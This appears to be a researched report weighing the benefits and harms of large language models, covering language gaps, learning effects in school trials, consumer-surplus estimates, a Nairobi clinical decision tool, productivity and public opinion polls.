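The gap between English and Japanese on MMLU fell from 20 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 with GPT-4o. Japanese speakers got far fewer wrong answers than before, but still almost twice as many as English speakers, so their relative disadvantage did not shrink. The gap disappeared with GPT-5.

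Japanese is a favourable case because it has many speakers in a rich country and plenty of published text. Swahili and Yoruba are among the 14 languages in the multilingual version of the test, but Microsoft reports only the average for all 14. If a model scored 90% in 12 languages and 60% in the other two, the average would still be about 86%. Thousands of other languages are not in the test. Multiple-choice questions also cannot show whether a model can handle spoken dialect or give correct information about local rules. For example, a chatbot might write perfect Swahili but give a Tanzanian farmer Kenya's rules for registering land.

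Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better language support. The share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. South Korean use of ChatGPT jumped after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. But the 14 languages in the test include a main language of only three of the 15 economies where use grew fastest, namely South Korea, Japan and El Salvador. The test results therefore can't show whether better language support drove growth in the other 12, where cheaper phones, new features or government policy may have mattered as much.

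Japan also shows that AI use can still lag after models become as good in a country's language as in English. GPT-5 does as well in Japanese as in English on this test, but 24.7% of working-age people in Japan used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33.0% in the United States, according to IT之家.

### Does experience give early users a lead?

A study of a million conversations from February 2026 found that people who have used Claude for longer get better results from it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. If people improve with practice, those who got access first will have a head start even after everyone else has the same model.

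However, longer use may not be the cause. Suppose 50 of 100 new users succeed at 70% of their tasks and the other 50 at 30%, averaging 50%. If 30 of the less successful users give up, the remaining 70 average about 59%, although nobody has improved. Early users may also have been more skilled from the start. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time and compare how they do on similar tasks. Even a real lead might be temporary, since latecomers can learn from others' experience and newer models may take less skill to use.

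### Who learns more, and who loses more?

*From chalkboards to chatbots*, a World Bank blog post about the bank's after-school trial in Nigeria, reports that girls started behind boys and "seemed to gain even more" from the sessions. At the University of Maryland, Liu and colleagues estimated that access to the AI assistant lowered grades more than twice as much for first-generation students (the first in their families to go to university) as for other students.

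| Study | Groups compared | Effect on each group | Strength of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, monthly exams | Top third and bottom third by earlier marks | −24% and −16% | Large sample, but students chose whether to use AI |
| China, monthly exams | Boys and girls | −21.6% and −18.4% | As above |
| Sierra Leone | Pupils 1 SD above and 1 SD below average in maths | +0.45 SD and +0.06 SD | Fairly strong |
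| Sierra Leone | Girls and boys | +0.31 SD and +0.23 SD | Difference could be chance |
| Sierra Leone | Grade 8 and grade 7 | +0.35 SD and −0.08 SD | Only 16 classes in grade 7 |
| Nigeria | Girls and boys | Girls appeared to gain more | No figures in the blog post |
| Maryland | First-generation and other students | Losses more than twice as large | Weak, with 30 instructors |

The result for stronger pupils in Sierra Leone is among the most reliable. If AI helped everyone equally, a difference that large would appear by chance in about one trial in 500. Google compared pupils in five ways (by maths, reading, gender, age and grade), which raises the probability of finding such a difference by chance to about one in 100, but that is still convincing.

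Grade may explain part of the difference, though. The gains were in grade 8, where pupils probably started with higher scores because both grades took the same test. The analysis by maths score did not allow the effect to differ by grade, so it may partly compare older pupils with younger ones. Google suspects that weak reading held some pupils back, but found no sign that better readers gained more. Most of the pupils read English so poorly that the trial could hardly test this.

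In China, the top third of students lost 24% and the bottom third 16%, which narrowed the gap between them. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, however, because Strömberg and colleagues give every loss as a share of the average score for all students. If that average is set at 100, an average loss of 20%, or 1.4 SD, implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the top third would average about 116 and the bottom third about 84, so losses of 24 and 16 points would be about 21% and 19% of each group's own average score.

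The results from China and Sierra Leone are compatible, because being good at a subject could make AI more helpful to a pupil in one setting and more harmful in another. A pupil who is good at maths can answer a tutor's questions, so she gets more out of the tutoring. She has probably also been learning more from her homework, so she has more to lose if a chatbot does it for her. Stronger students also tended to gain more in the American trial by Contractor and Reyes.

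The differences between girls and boys are more consistent. Girls seem to have gained more than boys in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and lost less in China. But the evidence for the first two differences is weak, and boys' heavier use accounts for most of the third (2.7 of the 3.2 percentage points, according to Strömberg and colleagues). The effects on equality also differed, because Nigerian girls were catching up with boys, while girls in the Chinese county were already ahead and extended their lead.

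The Maryland result should carry the least weight because even the average loss is doubtful. Liu and colleagues themselves describe the evidence of differences between groups as "generally limited". First-generation students may have good marks, so this comparison cannot show whether AI favours strong or weak students.

### The case that LLMs equalise

Rich people already have tutors, translators, doctors and lawyers, while many poor people have none. A free chatbot that is worse than a professional can therefore help poor people a great deal and rich people very little. Suppose that out of 100 medical decisions, people get 95 right with a doctor's advice, 85 with a chatbot's and 60 by guessing. Someone with no doctor gains 25 correct decisions by using the chatbot, and someone with a doctor gains none. Even though both can use the chatbot, the gap between them falls from 35 to 10.

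This argument holds even if poor people use chatbots less, and less skilfully, than rich people. It also applies to schools. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, especially in the countryside, teachers in the trial used Gemini both in class and to prepare lessons. Twelve of those who joined discussion groups afterwards told Google that Gemini had taught them something. Classes in the trial averaged about 37 pupils, so a chatbot that helps one teacher can help many children who have never used it. Capraro and colleagues add that generative AI can translate text, simplify it or turn it into audio, which helps people with disabilities and those who do not speak the dominant language.

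The argument is weaker if the chatbot gives worse advice in some languages. If it is right in 65 of 100 cases in the patient's own language, the gap between her and someone with a doctor falls only from 35 cases to 30. She may also be less able than a richer user to spot a mistake or pay for a second opinion.

### Do the people with the least help use chatbots to get it?

American court filings with invented cases show that some people without lawyers turn to chatbots, and that some of them come to harm. Liu and colleagues found that at Maryland, students who had the lowest marks at school were generally more likely to use the assistant, and Hispanic students were more likely to use it than white students. Not all of these differences were statistically significant. The students who might most need a tutor did use the assistant, but there is no sign that it raised their grades.

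About 84% of working-age people in the Global South did not use AI in the second quarter of 2026, and they probably include most of those who live far from a doctor or a good school. None of these usage figures shows whether a user would otherwise have seen a professional. A survey could ask users what they would have done without the chatbot. If most people with legal questions would have paid a lawyer, the chatbot saved them money. The case that chatbots reduce inequality would be much stronger if most would have given up, because the chatbot would then have given them help they did not have before.

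Where chatbots have clearly helped poorer pupils, others provided the resources those pupils lacked. In Sierra Leone, Google and its partners trained the teachers, provided the more capable Pro version of Gemini, and stationed a monitor in every school to charge the devices and fix technical problems. The World Bank reports that pupils in Nigeria learned more with each extra day they attended the programme, but floods, teachers' strikes and after-school jobs kept many away. Pupils who have to work after school are likely to be poor, so even a free programme can favour better-off pupils.

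The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries take cheap, task-specific AI and adapt it to local languages and needs instead of building the most advanced models. A small model that answers farmers' questions in Yoruba could do more for equality than another improvement in how models handle English. But it would reach only farmers with a phone, electricity and an internet connection, and about a third of people in the Global South are not online.

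## How large are the benefits, and can they be weighed against the harms?

People who think LLMs do more good than harm usually begin with the benefits to users, most of whom pay nothing. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, argue that official statistics miss most of what these users gain, because gross domestic product (GDP) counts a product at its price. If a free chatbot saves someone a $200 visit to an accountant, GDP may fall.

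The more ambitious argument for LLMs is that AI could speed up economic growth for a long time if it improves the way people make discoveries (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, raising growth by 0.1 percentage points would add about $30 billion in the first year and about $300 billion a year after ten. People who never use a chatbot would benefit too, for example from better medicines, so the gain would be a positive externality of LLMs. Discoveries also last longer than harms such as homework outsourcing, a habit schools can change within a few years.

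This is a strong argument, but the evidence for its two parts is very uneven. Economists have estimated the monetary value of what users gain, but nobody has yet shown that LLMs have raised long-run growth.

### What would people want to be paid to give up AI?

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated the average payment users would need to give up the tools. In March 2026 it was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. An update by Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user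 had fallen slightly since March, so the growth in the total came from new users.

The typical user values AI far less than the average suggests. Half of the users in March would have given it up for about $11. The curve fitted to the answers implies that nearly half of the $124.50 average comes from amounts between $200 and $500, which fewer than a quarter of users would turn down. If each person's valuation were capped at $200, the July total would be roughly $95 billion. But 12% of people refused even $500, and some of them may need thousands, so the true average could be higher.

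Nobody in these surveys received money or lost access, and people may answer differently when the offer is real. An earlier paper, *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, compared the method with experiments that had real consequences. Participants in the AI surveys came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and probably use AI more than most people. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. The estimate of $97 billion for 2024 is even less reliable. It multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month, according to slides by Collis, but a small survey in December 2024 found that the median user wanted only $0.52.

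The larger problem is that asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up chatbots leaves out the effects on others. A job applicant who wants $100 is thinking of her own applications, not of the employer who can no longer learn anything from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is not a full account of welfare, because it omits these effects and any loss of expertise.

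The survey also asked each person how much they would want to be paid to stop using AI while everyone else continued. If AI use is a collective trap, this inflates the amount, because part of the payment compensates people for falling behind. People who used AI at work wanted about $9 a month more than similar people who did not. They may find it more useful or fear competing without it, and the survey cannot separate these reasons.

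### Seven hours a week for scientists

The 637 scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, which they mostly put back into research. Codreanu and colleagues work at Google, Google DeepMind, the research group MIT FutureTech and several universities. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

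Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If checking time has not already been subtracted from the seven hours, someone who spends a quarter of them on it has just over five left. People can also misjudge how much time they save. The developers in METR's trial, who worked more slowly with AI, believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

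Saved hours do not turn directly into discoveries, because in fields such as biology somebody still has to run the experiments. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions. Suppose a laboratory has 12 ideas a year and can test ten. If AI gives it 20 ideas, it still tests ten, and it gains only by choosing better ones. Mathematics does not have this bottleneck because a computer can check a proof, and AI has solved a series of open problems there.

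In an OpenAI survey, 98% of scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026, *Science at the Frontier*). But these scientists had signed up for OpenAI's own research plan, so they were unlikely to be sceptics.

### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

The best evidence on health comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. An LLM checks their notes during each visit and shows a red warning if it detects a serious mistake, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, but the clinician makes the final decision.

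In the first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, which is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together. The reviewers saw only the written record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

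A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for this, the estimate slightly favoured AI, but the difference could be due to chance, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

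These results are compatible because most patients at such clinics recover whatever the clinician does, so fewer errors may prevent very few failures. The researchers calculated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays. Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases.

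The tool cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. It could be worth having even if its benefit to health is small. However, it advises trained staff in a well-run clinic, so the trial provides little evidence about people who ask ChatGPT about a rash at home.

### Why national productivity has not jumped

If LLMs were already making whole economies much more efficient, output per hour of work should be growing unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is close to the average annual growth since the late 1940s.

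LLMs could save time without a visible rise in measured productivity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that people use generative AI in between 1 and 7% of working hours. If the share is 5% and people get 20% more done in those hours, total output per hour rises by 1%. Spread over three years, that is about a third of a percentage point a year, which is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity growth. Output statistics also leave out help with a recipe or a tax form at home.

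Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that productivity was slow to respond to earlier technologies because companies first had to reorganise their work. A similar delay could explain why productivity has not jumped so far, but this is not evidence that it will.

### A calculation for the United States

The consumer surplus can at least be set against one harm in dollars, namely the earnings that young people lose if chatbots leave them knowing less. Each year brings another year of surplus and another group of school leavers, so the calculation compares one with the other. It uses four figures:

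- **Benefit.** Users gain $183 billion a year, as in the July 2026 estimate.
- **School leavers.** About 4 million young people reach the end of school each year, because the country has roughly 54 million pupils in 13 grades.
- **Earnings.** Each pupil's lifetime earnings are worth $1 million today, counting later dollars for less. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) used $522,000, or about $800,000 at current prices. A 2022 paper by Doty, Kane and colleagues implies about $1.2 million.
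- **Value of learning.** A loss of one standard deviation (SD) lowers earnings by 10%. Chetty and colleagues found that a much better teacher raised test scores by a little over 0.1 SD and earnings at age 28 by 1.3%, which implies roughly this ratio.

If every student in a year group permanently lost one SD, the group would lose $400 billion in total (4 million × $1 million × 10%). The actual cost depends on how many students are affected, how much each loses, and how much of the loss lasts into working life.

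| Loss per affected student | Students affected | Share of loss that lasts | Yearly cost | Surplus minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 50% | 50% | $20 billion | +$163 billion |
| 0.20 SD | 80% | 100% | $64 billion | +$119 billion |
| 0.84 SD | 80% | 50% | $134 billion | +$49 billion |
| 0.84 SD | 80% | 100% | $269 billion | −$86 billion |
| 1.40 SD | 80% | 50% | $224 billion | −$41 billion |
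| 1.40 SD | 80% | 100% | $448 billion | −$265 billion |

The 0.20 SD figure is close to the loss in the Turkish trial. In the Chinese county, where about 80% of students used AI, the estimated losses were 0.84 SD in maths and 1.40 SD in all subjects. The maths figure is the better one to use here because the research on earnings also measured scores in single subjects.

With these figures, the surplus exceeds the cost unless the average student permanently loses more than 0.46 SD. That would require American students to lose about as much as the Chinese study found and recover little of it. If chatbots instead permanently raised learning by 0.1 SD across the year group, they would add $40 billion to the benefits.

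The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Hanushek and colleagues found in 2015 that American adults who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned 28% more. This is a correlation, so it probably overstates how much people's earnings fall when they learn less, but other researchers use figures of this kind.

| Average lasting loss at which costs equal benefits | One SD is worth 10% of earnings | One SD is worth 28% of earnings |
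|---|---|---|
| Surplus of $183 billion | 0.46 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Surplus of $95 billion (no user counts for more than $200 a month) | 0.24 SD | 0.08 SD |

In the bottom right-hand case, a loss half as large as the one in the Turkish trial would be enough for the harms to outweigh the benefits, if it affected everyone and lasted. That case can't be ruled out, because the lasting effect of chatbots on American pupils and the right value of the surplus are too uncertain. The favourable result is still more likely on present evidence.

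### What the sum leaves out

The calculation leaves out damage to trust. Nobody has a credible price for a voter dismissing a genuine recording, or for a court order based on invented cases. It also omits damage to hiring, the loss of shared knowledge, distress among a small number of vulnerable users, and the lost pay of beginners who never get a first job. The benefits it omits are faster science, the profits of AI companies, and gains to children and people over 64, who are not in the count of users.

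Lost wages are also an imperfect measure of lost learning. People use what they learn at school to vote, bring up children and judge what they read, and wages don't reflect any of this. But if everyone learns less, each person's rank among job applicants stays the same, so wages may fall by less than comparisons between individuals suggest. AI could also change the value of the skills taught at school.

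Adding up dollars treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Economists who want to give more weight to poor people often weight each dollar in inverse proportion to income, so a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income. Suppose half of the $183 billion in gains goes to people earning $40,000 and half to people earning $160,000, and a dollar counts at face value for someone earning $80,000. The poorer group's gains then double and the richer group's gains halve, for a total of $229 billion. If the learning losses fall entirely on students who would have earned about $40,000, they double too. The net result in the third row of the first table, where the cost is $134 billion, then changes from a gain of $49 billion to a loss of $39 billion.

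The surveys found that valuations depended only weakly on income, but nobody knows which American students lose most. The weights matter even more in comparisons between countries. Under these weights, a monthly gain of about $4 for a user who earns $2,000 a year counts as much as a monthly gain of $124.50 for an American who earns $60,000. Even a modest benefit to poor users abroad could therefore outweigh everything counted for Americans, provided that chatbots reach those users.

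### What does the public think?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, however the pollster words the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that had recruited people at random instead of letting them sign up, and more people were negative than positive in all five. The table shows three of these surveys and a separate AP-NORC poll, which Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. AP-NORC is a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

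| Survey | What it asked about | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% "more concerned than excited" | 9% "more excited than concerned" |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% more harm | 34% more good |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |
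| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The speed of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast | 8% too slow |

Pew offered a middle option and 37% took it, which helps explain why so few people gave a positive answer. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 27% thought the pace of AI development was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still expect it to do more good than harm.

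All of these questions are about AI in general. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned. Someone with that fear may answer the other questions negatively too, whatever they think chatbots do to schools or the news. The polls are therefore weak evidence about the effects of LLMs so far.

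Americans' views of AI are also unusual. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive than negative about AI, and the exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Frequent users tended to trust AI more, but Gallup could not tell whether using it builds trust or trust leads people to use it (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

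At least two-thirds of American adults who use chatbots do not expect AI to have a positive effect on society, though some of them expect no effect or are unsure. Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots and only 16% expect a positive effect (Mitchell, 2026, *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*). Even if everyone in that 16% uses chatbots, they make up less than a third of users.

People can reasonably use chatbots while worrying about AI's effect on society. Someone may use a chatbot for job applications because other applicants do, and still wish that nobody did. Others may be content with today's chatbots but worried about later systems. People may also know their own experience well but judge everyone else's from alarming news stories, in which case they will overestimate the harm to society.

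### Calculators, television and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. Society would then have time to adapt. Supporters of this view often point out that parents and teachers also feared calculators, television and social media. Researchers have since tested those fears, with mixed results.

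Calculators did the least harm. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally became slightly better at pencil-and-paper maths. The exception was fourth grade, where prolonged use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. This fits the evidence on LLMs, which suggests that a tool does the most damage when it replaces practice a beginner still needs.

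The effect of television depended on what people watched and what it replaced. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) compared American cities that got television at different times in the 1940s and 1950s. Children who had it before they started school did no worse in later tests, and possibly a little better. But Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019) found that the spread of commercial cable television across Norway lowered young men's scores in ability tests.

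Some of the fear about social media was justified. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, so Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) could use difference-in-differences to estimate its effect. They found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The study appeared nearly two decades after Facebook's launch, and governments still disagree about how to respond.

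The comparison with earlier technologies is a good reason to distrust predictions that a new tool will ruin people's minds. Critics tend to notice the old skill that declines and overlook the new one that replaces it. But people who list past false alarms often leave out the alarms that turned out to be right. Farrell and colleagues call the concerns about print, markets and bureaucracies "justified", and stress that it took sustained effort to build the institutions that limited the damage.

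LLMs also differ from calculators in ways that make adaptation harder. A calculator does the arithmetic, but the pupil still has to read the problem and decide what to calculate. An LLM can do all three, and it can also write history essays. ChatGPT reached more than a billion weekly users in under four years, which is less time than many pupils spend in secondary school. Calculators also stopped changing in ways that mattered to teachers, whereas next year's chatbots may be able to complete assignments that this year's cannot. Many exam boards responded to calculators by setting one maths paper with them and one without. Schools can do the same with chatbots, but they would have to do it in almost every subject.
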